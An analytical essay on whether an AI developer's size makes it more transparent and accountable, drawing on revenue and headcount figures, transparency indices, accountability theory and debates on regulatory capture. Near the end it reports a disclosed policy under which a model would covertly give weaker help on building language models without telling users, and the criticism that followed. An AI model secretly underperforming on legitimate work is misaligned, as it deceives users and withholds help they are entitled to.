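# Whether the Size of an AI Developer Affects Its Transparency and Public Accountability

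## What size, transparency and accountability mean for an AI developer

AI developers are organisations that train foundation models. These are large models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that learn from very broad data and have many uses. The developers range in size from fewer than two hundred employees to more than a million. Researchers, legislators and the developers themselves disagree about how much the public should be able to learn about this work and whether size helps. On one view, a big developer can afford serious safety work and is watched by so many people that it cannot easily hide a failure. On the other, size brings secrecy and political influence, and what a developer publishes depends on its incentives and its leaders' choices.

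Part of this disagreement comes from people using the same words to mean different things. "Large" refers to money in the argument that large developers can pay for safety research, but to the number of users, or perhaps fame, in the argument that large developers get watched. A company can be very large by one of these measures and ordinary by another. "Accountable" also has more than one meaning, because a company can publish hundreds of pages without having to answer to anyone, or be required to answer to a regulator in documents that the public never reads.

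### Five measures of size

Headcount is usually the first measure of size people use, but it is hard to establish for private companies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 about 21 months earlier, according to the registration statement for its stock-market listing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, Tetley (2026) reported in *Fortune*. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has only a few hundred, according to 冯 (2026) in *DeepSeek无人创业*. For Midjourney, which makes an image generator, Kayman and Segal (2025) give 163, while AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives both 173 and "fewer than 50" in the same profile. Headcount is also a less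 complete measure than it used to be. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so counting employees understates how much work the company can do.

Revenue is a better guide than headcount to what a developer can afford, and the two can grow at very different rates. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, Anthropic's headcount rose a little more than fivefold while its quarterly revenue rose 86-fold. The company took in 33 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026 and earned 6.6 million dollars per employee over the latest twelve months, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was 10 billion dollars, against about 17 billion for Anthropic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI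 Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. OpenAI expects revenue of about 35 billion dollars for all of 2026, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

However, a developer with high revenue may not have money to spare. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of 10.9 billion dollars in that quarter, which was more than its revenue, while Anthropic lost 567 million.

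Outsiders also learn these numbers in different ways. Anthropic had to put its own in a prospectus. OpenAI's reached the press through an anonymous source. Midjourney publishes no accounts, and the usual figure for its 2024 revenue, about $300 million, comes from a lawsuit that Hollywood studios brought against it, as Globes' *המהפך של מידג'רני* explained.

Market value is the price investors put on the whole company, so it reflects both its present business and their hopes for its future. Anthropic was worth roughly 1.75 trillion dollars at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars, but according to NTV it has so far found only 11 billion of the 20 billion it wants at that price. DeepSeek's latest fundraising implies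 a value of 86 billion dollars, by the calculation in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Midjourney has never taken outside money, so no investor has priced it.

None of these measures accounts for an owner's wealth. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds 67.4% of the company and has a fortune of about 55 billion dollars. Nearly all of that must be his DeepSeek stake, so it is wealth on paper. But The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that Liang also put about 20 billion yuan (close to 3 billion dollars) into the company's first external funding round. Few organisations with a few hundred staff have access to that much money.

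Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Of the five measures, it is probably the best indicator of how capable the model is, and California's lawmakers combined it with revenue to define a large developer. It is also the measure that outsiders can check least often. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that OpenAI's technical report on its GPT-4 model left out the training compute, along with the model's size, hardware and training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) still listed training compute among four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque.

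OpenAI has far more users than any other developer discussed here. The company says its products reach more than a billion people a week, in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. ChatGPT's roughly 100 million paying customers make up 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies about 1.2 billion weekly users. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) gives older figures of 20 million monthly users for Anthropic and 800 million for OpenAI. Anthropic still earns more than OpenAI because it sells heavily to businesses. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over a year.

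Amazon and IBM also train foundation models, but this is a sideline for both companies. In 2024, Amazon had about 1.56 million employees and revenue of $638 billion, while IBM had about 270,000 employees and revenue of $63 billion. The table leaves out training compute because few developers disclose it. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Developer | Staff | Revenue (dollars) | Market value (dollars) | Users | Sources |
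|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 1.56 million (2024) | 638 billion (2024) | about 2.3 trillion (end of 2024) | – | Company accounts and share price |
| IBM | about 270,000 (2024) | 63 billion (2024) | about 200 billion (end of 2024) | – | Company accounts and share price |
| Anthropic | 5,300 (September 2026) | 33 billion (first nine months of 2026) | about 1.75 trillion (November 2026) | 20 million a month (2025) | IBTimes UK; Mint; Associated Press; Asianet Newsable |
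| OpenAI | about 4,500 (March 2026) | about 35 billion (2026, expected) | 1.25 trillion (round under way, late 2026) | over 1 billion a week (2026) | Tetley; NTV; The Straits Times; Financial Express |
| DeepSeek | a few hundred (November 2026) | – | 86 billion (November 2026) | – | 冯; The Straits Times |
| Midjourney | 163 (May 2025) | about 300 million (2024) | none set | over 21 million members of its chat server, not all paying | Kayman and Segal; Globes |

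IBM has about fifty times as many staff as Anthropic, but Anthropic's market value is more than eight times what IBM's was at the end of 2024, and no plausible change in IBM's share price since then would close that gap. IBM earned roughly $230,000 per employee in 2024, compared with Anthropic's $6.6 million. Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI on revenue and market value but has far fewer users. In 2025 it had about as many users as Midjourney, though Claude's audience has very likely grown since.

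Most of the people in Amazon's and IBM's staff totals, such as warehouse workers and consultants, never work on AI models. The team that builds the models, and would have to write the safety documents, may be no bigger than a specialist AI developer's. Amazon ranks first on every measure for which it has a figure, and Midjourney is the smallest by both staff and revenue. The order of the companies in between depends on the measure, and most of the argument over size concerns those companies.

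### Transparency and open weights

A developer is transparent to the extent that it tells the public how it builds, tests, releases and monitors its models. People often confuse this with releasing open weights, which means letting anyone download the numbers a model learned in training. Stanford HAI calls a model open if its weights are publicly available, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices.

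Open weights help with scrutiny because outside researchers can run the model and probe it without asking permission. But nobody can tell from the weights where the training data came from, what tests the developer ran before release, or who uses the model now. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, and Stanford HAI found all three quite opaque. IBM and AI21 Labs, a small Israeli developer, release weights and disclose a great deal. Developers with closed models can also be transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) ranked Writer, which sells AI to businesses and keeps the weights of its flagship model closed, among the three most transparent of the 13 companies it scored. Open developers are somewhat more transparent on average, but with groups this small, a couple of companies can move the average a long way.

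Wan and colleagues score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, grouped by stage of a model's life. The 34 upstream indicators cover the data, human labour, computing power and methods that go into a model. One of them concerns how the developer pays and protects the people who produce its training data. Another 30 indicators cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The downstream indicators cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model, how the developer enforces its usage rules and whether it reports incidents of misuse. Bommasani and colleagues noted that companies often defend secrecy by arguing that the information is proprietary or that sharing it would be dangerous. The commercial argument applies most naturally to upstream information, which a rival could use to copy how the model was made.

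Much of what developers disclose about a model is in its system card, which some companies call a model card. The developer publishes this document with the model to report its abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. When a card is late, people use the model without being able to see its test results. Google was significantly late in publishing the card for its Gemini 2.5 model, and British lawmakers took up the matter because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

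A safety framework is a standing policy, not a report on one model. A developer uses it to set out which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, such as adding safeguards or holding back the release. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company says it designed partly to manage the risk of AI systems helping to build more advanced versions of themselves.

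In external testing, people outside the company evaluate the model. Wan and colleagues give a developer one point for disclosing which outside bodies evaluated a model before release and another for disclosing which parties it contracted to evaluate the model's risks. The second disclosure is useful because contracted testers depend on the developer for their fees.

### Accountability

All of these documents could exist without anyone being able to act on what they contain, so they do not by themselves amount to accountability as Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). In his definition, one party (the actor) is obliged to explain its conduct to another (the forum) and defend it. The forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result. Bovens was writing about the European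 Union, but his definition also applies easily to companies.

Bovens defines most of these terms broadly. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a single journalist. The obligation can be informal or voluntary. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity that damages a career, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing and leave the penalty to parliament. Consequences only have to be possible. Some scholars would drop even that condition and count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens keeps it, arguing that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from handing over information without commitment.

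How accountable an AI developer is depends heavily on how broadly accountability is defined. If press coverage counts as a forum and embarrassment as a consequence, a company with a billion users faces accountability every day. Much of that coverage would not count under a stricter definition that requires the forum to be able to compel an answer.

Bommasani and colleagues call transparency an essential precondition for public accountability. Bovens would agree, but adds that it is not sufficient, because a document can be published without any particular forum examining it. AI21 Labs is an example of disclosure without accountability. In 2024 it disclosed that training its model had taken 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, but in 2025 it disclosed neither figure. Wan and colleagues could record the change and withhold the points, which is a kind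 of judgement, but they could not require AI21 to give the figures or explain why it had stopped.

Anthropic's stock-market listing shows that a developer can be accountable for a time without public disclosure. On 1 June 2026 the company confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Anthropic, 2026). The commission could ask questions, Anthropic had to provide an account, and the company could not go public until the commission had finished its review. The public could not read that account until the filing of 26 October, nearly five months later. The commission reviews whether investors get an adequate account, which is a narrower question than whether the models are safe. Still, the filing made some safety information public. The first of the 88 risk factors in the prospectus is that Anthropic's models have behaved, and may again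 behave, in unintended or misaligned ways.

Investors can also be a forum that holds a developer to account, but how far they can do so depends on their votes. Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so the other shareholders can ask questions but usually cannot outvote them. In DeepSeek's first outside funding round, China's state-backed AI fund was the only investor to get voting rights. One of these companies is worth about twenty times as much as the other, and very few people control each of them.

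The Frontier Model Forum is a doubtful example of a forum in Bovens's sense. It is an industry body for AI safety whose members are mostly the largest US developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Bovens's account includes professional associations, so an association of peers can be a forum, but only if it can question and judge its members and they may face consequences as a result. Even then, the developers would be judging one another, whereas public accountability requires judgement by outsiders.

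## The case that large developers are easier to hold to account

People who think large AI developers are easier to hold to account than small ones make three separate arguments: large developers can afford the work that accountability requires, they attract more scrutiny, and they are few enough for a government to keep track of. Whether a developer can afford the work depends on its revenue or its access to investors' money, while the scrutiny it attracts probably depends more on its number of users and market value. The third argument is mostly about training compute, because few companies can pay for the largest training runs.

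### Capacity

Before the public can learn much about a model's risks, someone has to test it for dangerous abilities, protect its weights from theft and document the results. Much of this costs about the same whether the model has ten thousand users or a billion. Long research projects are an even clearer example of a fixed cost, because they may produce nothing for years. A developer with high revenue gives up a smaller share of it to do this work.

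Accounting researchers reason the same way about ordinary companies. Samaha, Khlif and Dahawy (2016), in *Compliance with IAS/IFRS and its Determinants*, write that large firms are "generally more able to face costs of compliance" with international accounting standards. They cite a 1993 paper by Lang and Lundholm for the idea that part of the cost may be fixed.

Suppose that a decent programme of evaluation and reporting costs 5 million dollars a year. A developer with annual revenue of 20 million dollars would spend 25% of its revenue on the programme, or three months' worth. A developer with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars would spend 0.025%, or a little over two hours' worth. Midjourney would take about six days to earn the money at its reported 2024 revenue, while Anthropic would take about one hour at its average pace in the first nine months of 2026.

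Treating the cost as fixed is too favourable to large developers, since they tend to have more models and products to test. But they would still have a large advantage if the cost rose with the square root of revenue. The 20-billion-dollar developer would then pay about 158 million dollars, or 0.8% of its revenue, which is about a thirtieth of the share the small developer would pay. The advantage disappears only if the cost rises in proportion to revenue, in which case the large developer's programme would cost 5 billion dollars a year.

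The argument is weaker for disclosures that cost almost nothing. A developer normally knows how much compute it used to train a model, and publishing the number takes very little work, so cost is unlikely to explain why AI21 Labs stopped publishing its figure in 2025. Capacity should therefore matter most for testing, security and research, and much less for upstream disclosure. Small developers can also reduce or cover some of the fixed costs by paying an outside evaluator that spreads the cost of its tools over many clients, or by raising money from investors, as DeepSeek did.

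A bigger problem is that a company may be unwilling to pay for something it can afford. Anthropic (2025) came close to conceding this when it endorsed SB 53, a California bill requiring large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. It warned that without the bill, competition might give labs increasing reason to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Higher revenue does not remove that pressure, and in one respect adds to it, because the cost of delay grows with sales. If testing held up a release for two weeks and cost the developer 5% of its sales in that time, the 20-billion-dollar developer would lose about 38 million dollars, far more than the programme itself costs, while the 20-million-dollar developer would lose about 38 thousand.

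The capacity argument would be much weaker if rich developers regularly disclosed less than much poorer ones, and there is at least one example of this. When Bommasani and colleagues scored 10 developers in 2023, Amazon came last with 12 points out of 100 and got none of the 32 upstream points. Hugging Face, a much smaller company, was one of four developers well above the average of 37, although the comparison is slightly unfair because an open collaboration called BigScience built the model that Hugging Face was scored on. AI21 Labs is also small, but it scored well below average and got no upstream points. Scores for ten companies in a single year can show that money is not enough to ensure transparency, but they are weak evidence about whether it helps.

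### Visibility

Outsiders have more reason to look into a large developer than a small one. A journalist gets more readers for a story about a product with a billion users, and a regulator can protect more people with one investigation. Someone who sues a large company can expect it to be able to pay. If the company is publicly traded, investors read its filings too. Researchers who study corporate disclosure often assume that larger companies face more scrutiny. Pham (2025), in *Determinants of corporate social responsibility disclosure in emerging markets*, writes that larger firms "are more exposed to public scrutiny and regulatory demands". Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, write of large global companies that "investor scrutiny, media attention, and regulatory obligation give them reasons to disclose".

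Large developers also have more employees who might speak out. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming a whistleblower in a given year, independently of the others. A company with Midjourney's 163 staff would have about a 3% chance of at least one whistleblower, and a company with Anthropic's 5,300 would have about a 65% chance. This probably overstates the difference, because the chance depends on how many people know a secret, and a large company can restrict it to a small team.

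The visibility argument works only if the attention also changes what the company does. Accounting researchers explain this change with a theory called the political cost hypothesis. Politicians are more likely to try to tax or regulate a large, profitable company, so its managers have a reason to report in ways that make this less likely. *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1978) combined political costs with taxes, regulation, managers' pay and bookkeeping costs in one model. The model predicted that large companies would support a new accounting standard if it lowered their reported earnings, and that other companies would oppose it if the extra bookkeeping was expensive enough to make lobbying worthwhile. Watts and Zimmerman tested this on companies' submissions to the US accounting standards board about adjusting accounts for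 inflation, and the results were consistent with the model.

Watts and Zimmerman give the visibility argument only limited support, because they were explaining why a large company might want to look less profitable, not why it might want to tell the public more. Later researchers extended the idea to disclosure. Samaha and colleagues, for example, argue that politically visible companies may follow stricter standards and disclose more to reduce their political risk. That is plausible, but an AI developer with the same motive might publish long, reassuring documents and leave out whatever would invite regulation. Pham cites a study by Su and colleagues which found that media exposure makes companies disclose more about their social record, though the pressure may lead them to favour quantity over substance.

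Larger companies seem to disclose more on average. Pham pooled 19 studies of firm size and social and environmental disclosure, measuring size by total assets or market value, and found an effect of 0.290 (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.459). Pham does not name the unit, but the confidence intervals match a standard transformation of the correlation coefficient. If that is the unit, the correlation is about 0.28, and size would account for roughly 8% of the variation in disclosure between companies.

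However, the studies' results vary widely, and about 97% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance differences in who was sampled. A rough calculation from Pham's numbers suggests that the true effect has a standard deviation of around 0.35 across settings. If so, larger companies would disclose less than smaller ones in about one setting in five.

Samaha and colleagues found a smaller effect when they pooled 17 papers on compliance with international accounting standards. The average correlation between compliance and firm size was 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.050 to 0.220), which would account for less than 2% of the variation in compliance. Compliance was much more strongly correlated, at 0.482, with having foreign owners or listings on several stock exchanges. This suggests that who is watching a company, and what it needs from them, matters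 more than how big it is. The correlation with size was significant only in countries with weak protection for investors. That may make the finding more relevant to AI, where most disclosure was voluntary until recently, but this is a guess.

Most other reviews also find that larger companies disclose more, but none gives a usable effect size. *Corporate attributes and corporate social disclosures* (Majumder, Li and colleagues, 2019) found a significant positive association between company size and social disclosure across 35 articles. *Internet financial reporting determinants* (Mokhtar, 2017) found a significant positive association between size and financial reporting on the internet across 59 papers, which Mokhtar took as confirmation of the political cost hypothesis. *The determinants of corporate disclosure* (2010), a review of 16 articles, tested seven company traits including size,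 but the only significant association its summary mentions is with the size of the company's audit firm.

Research on risk disclosure is closer to what the public wants from AI developers, and its results are more mixed. *The association between risk disclosure and firm characteristics* (Khlif and Hussainey, 2016) analysed 42 studies and found that the link between company size and risk disclosure depended on every factor it tested, including the legal system, the industry, whether disclosure was mandatory and how the studies measured size. *Organisational Characteristics, Corporate Governance and Corporate Risk Disclosure* (Adamu, 2021) reviewed 46 papers, many of which found that larger companies disclose more. But a study of 25 of the world's top banks found that size did not explain how much they disclosed about market risk. The same may be true of the leading AI developers, because once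 every company in a group is big enough to attract attention, being even bigger may not lead to much more disclosure.

Adamu also describes a study of eight German banks that fits the visibility argument unusually well. Size had no effect on the banks' risk disclosure in 2005 and 2006, but larger banks disclosed more in 2007 and 2008, as the financial crisis drew attention to the industry. The banks' relative sizes probably changed much less than the attention did. But eight banks is a very small sample, and the crisis changed many other things too.

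Most of this research cannot separate visibility from capacity, because both predict that larger companies disclose more. Profitability gives a partial check. If spare money were the main reason, more profitable companies should also disclose more, but the evidence for this is weak. Majumder and colleagues found no significant association, and neither did Pham, whose estimate across 14 studies was 0.068. Samaha and colleagues found a small one of 0.100. These results slightly favour visibility, though a company that makes little profit can still have high revenue over which to spread its fixed costs.

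Saeri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on AI. They searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value, and of a random 100 from the next 900, to see whether each company acknowledged any of 24 risks from AI. Of the 100 largest, 68% acknowledged at least one, compared with an estimated 38% of the 1,000 largest. Since the 1,000 include the top 100, the share among the other 900 is about 35%. Differences in industry do not seem to explain the gap. The top 100 acknowledged more risks on average than the top 1,000 in six of the seven sectors, and the seventh had only three companies in the top 100.

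This sample is much weaker evidence on whether larger AI developers disclose more than smaller ones. It includes 13 developers of general-purpose AI from the top 100 but only two from the other 900. The 13 acknowledged 8.1 risks on average. Anthropic and OpenAI are missing because neither was listed on a stock market when the researchers drew the sample in December 2025. Acknowledging a risk also requires little disclosure, since a company can do it in one sentence without describing any response.

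A large company that politicians watch closely may also have the money and connections to influence them. Accounting researchers call this the political power theory, and tax data can be used to compare it with the political cost theory. Larger companies should pay a higher share of their profits in tax if political costs dominate, and a lower share if political power dominates. *Taxes and firm size* (Belz, von Hagen and Steffens, 2019) collected 56 studies of this question and found no clear tendency either way. For AI developers, the visibility argument would fail if greater attention mostly led to more lobbying and more careful public relations, with little new information for outsiders.

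### Number

A government has a limited number of people who can judge whether a powerful AI model is safe. If an agency has 50 such people and five developers to monitor, it can assign ten to each. With 500 developers, each person would have to cover ten. The agency would also have to learn how each developer's systems and staff work, and much of that effort is the same for a small company as for a large one.

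Having few developers to monitor helps only if the unmonitored ones are much less dangerous. Anthropic relied on this assumption when it wrote that SB 53 "appropriately focuses on large companies developing the most powerful AI systems". It described startups and smaller companies as "less likely to develop powerful models" and said they should not bear unnecessary burdens. This position makes most sense if a state can cover most of the risk by watching a few large companies, though Anthropic did not argue that a few large companies are easier to monitor.

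Having fewer developers to oversee does not give the state access to what happens inside them, though. Saeri and colleagues note that neither regulators nor researchers can directly inspect how a company identifies and manages the risks of its AI systems. Even an agency with ten experts per developer may still depend on what each developer chooses to disclose. Each refusal also matters more when there are few developers. If one of five stops cooperating, the agency loses information about a fifth of the industry and has only four others to compare it with.

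The argument also supports having few developers, which is different from having large ones. If two developers merge, the agency has one fewer to monitor, but the merged company has no new reason to be open.

The clearest evidence against the argument would be a very dangerous model from a developer that nobody was monitoring. SB 53 covers models based on training compute, and Anthropic called its threshold of 10^26 FLOP an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall outside it. That risk grows as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, because more companies can then build them without crossing the threshold. DeepSeek, for example, has only a few hundred staff but already matters to regulators.

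## The case that size brings neither transparency nor public benefit

Some people who doubt that size makes AI developers more accountable think it makes no difference. They argue that a developer publishes what its incentives and leaders favour, whether it has 200 employees or 5,000. Others make the stronger claim that growth makes developers less accountable, because a larger developer has more to lose from openness and more power over the people who might check it.

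The weak version predicts no correlation between size and disclosure, and the strong version predicts that larger developers disclose less. Research on ordinary companies mostly finds a small positive correlation, which is evidence against both versions, especially the strong one. But a believer in the strong version can reply that counting disclosures is the wrong test, because if a developer publishes twice as much while its influence grows tenfold, the public is arguably worse off.

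Employees of the developers themselves have supported something like the weak version. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reported on an open letter that current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote in June 2024. The signatories wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight. They also said the companies knew a lot about their systems' risks that the public did not, and had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic were then fairly young companies, while DeepMind belonged to one of the most valuable companies in the world, yet the signatories made the same complaint about all three. They did not compare these developers with smaller ones, though, so the letter cannot show that size is irrelevant.

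### What a large developer can lose

A developer that describes its training data may give copyright holders evidence against it. If it explains its training methods, competitors can copy them. If it records before release that a model is dangerous, someone the model later harms can use the record to show that the developer knew. These risks probably grow with the size of the business, but large developers won't necessarily be more secretive, because the benefits of disclosure may grow too.

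Suppose publishing some detail has a 1% chance of costing a developer a tenth of its annual revenue. The expected cost is $20,000 for a developer with revenue of $20 million, and $20 million for one with revenue of $20 billion. If publishing earns either company goodwill worth $100,000, only the small one should publish. But if the main benefit is greater trust from business customers, it might also be a thousand times larger for the large developer. Size would then make no difference, as in the weak version. So the strong version holds only if the costs of disclosure grow faster with size than the benefits. This seems plausible for training data and methods, where customers gain little from the details and competitors could gain a lot. It is less plausible for safety testing, which large customers may want to see.

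Copyright is a weaker example than it appears. Hollywood studios sued even Midjourney, so a developer does not have to be very large to have a reason to withhold information about its data.

The evidence on trade secrets is better. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators as they worked. Another person familiar with past dealings with the companies said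 that evaluators can need information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Both companies disputed part of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information without seeking approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The talks were moving quickly, and Anthropic's position seems to have softened within days. The episode shows that two of the largest specialist developers, by revenue and market value, wanted to protect their secrets even while promising openness, but not that a small developer would have been more open.

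### Influence over rules and research

Large developers may also be able to influence the people meant to hold them to account. Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry comes to dominate the agencies or legislators that oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows much more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in few hands. AI meets all three, and the third is directly about size.

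Capture can also produce strict rules, which a large company may prefer because its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow them. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, made this argument early on in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He criticised a proposal to license the development of the most advanced models, and pointed out that many of the people who wrote the proposal had connections to OpenAI and Google. He argued that licensing would make it harder for new companies to compete and would give a small, unelected board power over who could build the technology. The companies with full access to the models would also know far more than the governments regulating them.

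In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* objected that this could make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules.

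This argument can make almost anything a large developer does look like capture, whether it opposes a law to escape oversight or supports one to shut out competitors. A fairer test is whether the law requires large developers to give up something they would rather keep, such as control over what evaluators publish. Lobbying records can also help answer this.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies building the most advanced AI models largely decide what independent evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. Evaluators usually get access because a company has invited them or is paying them. Some have also had very little time to finish their work, or too little information about the model. Kalkar and her co-authors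 belong to organisations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation, so they have an interest in better terms for evaluators, but their description is consistent with what Reuters found.

Large companies also pay for much of the research on AI. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compared AI papers funded by large technology companies with papers that had public funding or none. The company-funded papers were cited more, and their citation patterns were more insular and favoured recent work more. This suggests that the companies strongly influence what AI researchers read and build on. The study does not show that company money changes the findings, and well-funded papers might attract more citations because researchers with more computing power can run better experiments.

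### Dependence

Even researchers who take no money from a developer may need its data. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists data that only the companies can see, including usage records, safety incident reports and internal test results. It argues that outsiders can hardly verify any claim about safety without them. Small developers also keep such data private, but the public loses more when a large developer does, because researchers could learn much more about AI's effects on society from the records of a product with a billion weekly users than from those of a product with a million.

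The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, argues that smaller companies also depend on large ones. According to its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, new AI companies cannot grow or reach customers without infrastructure that firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google control. Its examples are OpenAI, which Microsoft had backed, and Anthropic, which Amazon and Google had backed. If this is right, a developer's own headcount or revenue understates the size of the interests behind it, and new developers do less to disperse power than their number suggests.

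The report's description of AI as a bubble with no profitable uses has dated badly, as Anthropic's revenue has since risen sharply. But the argument about concentration does not depend on AI failing commercially, and it may matter more if AI succeeds. According to Asianet Newsable's *Concerns Grow Over AI Market Power Concentration and Systemic Risks*, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that a few dominant AI companies could capture a disproportionate share of the financial gains, leaving smaller businesses and their workers with fewer opportunities. Barr's concern would remain even if those companies were completely transparent, since publishing more information does not redistribute the gains.

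### Private decisions about public matters

Some critics think the biggest problem is who gets to decide. In *The chilling truth about the AI industry*, Baggs and Goodall interview the journalist Karen Hao, who says of AI companies that "we don't get to elect them, we don't get to oust them". Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, ask why competing companies should decide how fast to develop a technology they themselves consider dangerous. Each company can believe it is behaving responsibly and still refuse to slow down because the others won't.

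Car company managers are unelected too, and most people accept this, partly because governments set safety rules for cars. So Hao's complaint is strongest where a company's decision affects many people and no public body can overrule it.

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that restricting access to the most advanced AI is leading to a world in which a handful of private companies decide who can work on it and what research they can do. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he understands why this makes some people want to restrict access.

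His example is a policy that Anthropic adopted when it released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. The model's 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with building advanced language models, such as designing their training systems, without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, preserved the original wording. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or lightly retraining it. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

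Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company made the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Willison (2026) also reprinted the company's explanation for the secrecy, which was that a visible safeguard takes longer to get right because users can probe it for weaknesses.

The policy infuriated AI researchers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Howard objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research while sabotaging other people's. Within two days, Anthropic had apologised and made the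 restriction visible, so Fable now notifies users when it routes such a request to an older model.

Konwinski takes little comfort from the reversal. For him, the problem was that Anthropic's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

The obvious reply is that scrutiny worked, and unusually fast. Anthropic disclosed the policy, outsiders found it by reading a very long document closely, and the company changed course. A little-known developer might have followed the same policy for months before anyone noticed. But the policy would also have mattered less, because researchers could have switched to a better model.

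I think the reply is right about the secrecy and weaker on the question of power.

Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. The people who forced the change were mostly AI researchers and developers with large audiences, and no regulator or court had to approve either decision. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to stop others from using its models to build competing ones.

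Konwinski's remedy is a research commons, an open institution where scientists from universities and companies could work on the most advanced AI without joining a private developer. It would need enormous computing power, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He admits it could not match the budgets of the largest private developers, but hopes limited resources would lead its researchers to ideas those developers overlook.

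A commons of this kind would itself be a large organisation by training compute, so Konwinski's real objection is to private control. The commons would also have to decide who may use its computers and whether to release a dangerous model. Those decisions might be more legitimate if it answered to the public, but his essay does not explain how it would. The AI Now Institute instead rejects the industry's pursuit of ever larger models, and wants firm legal limits on the most harmful uses of AI and an end to companies "grading [their] own homework".

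### Talk and practice

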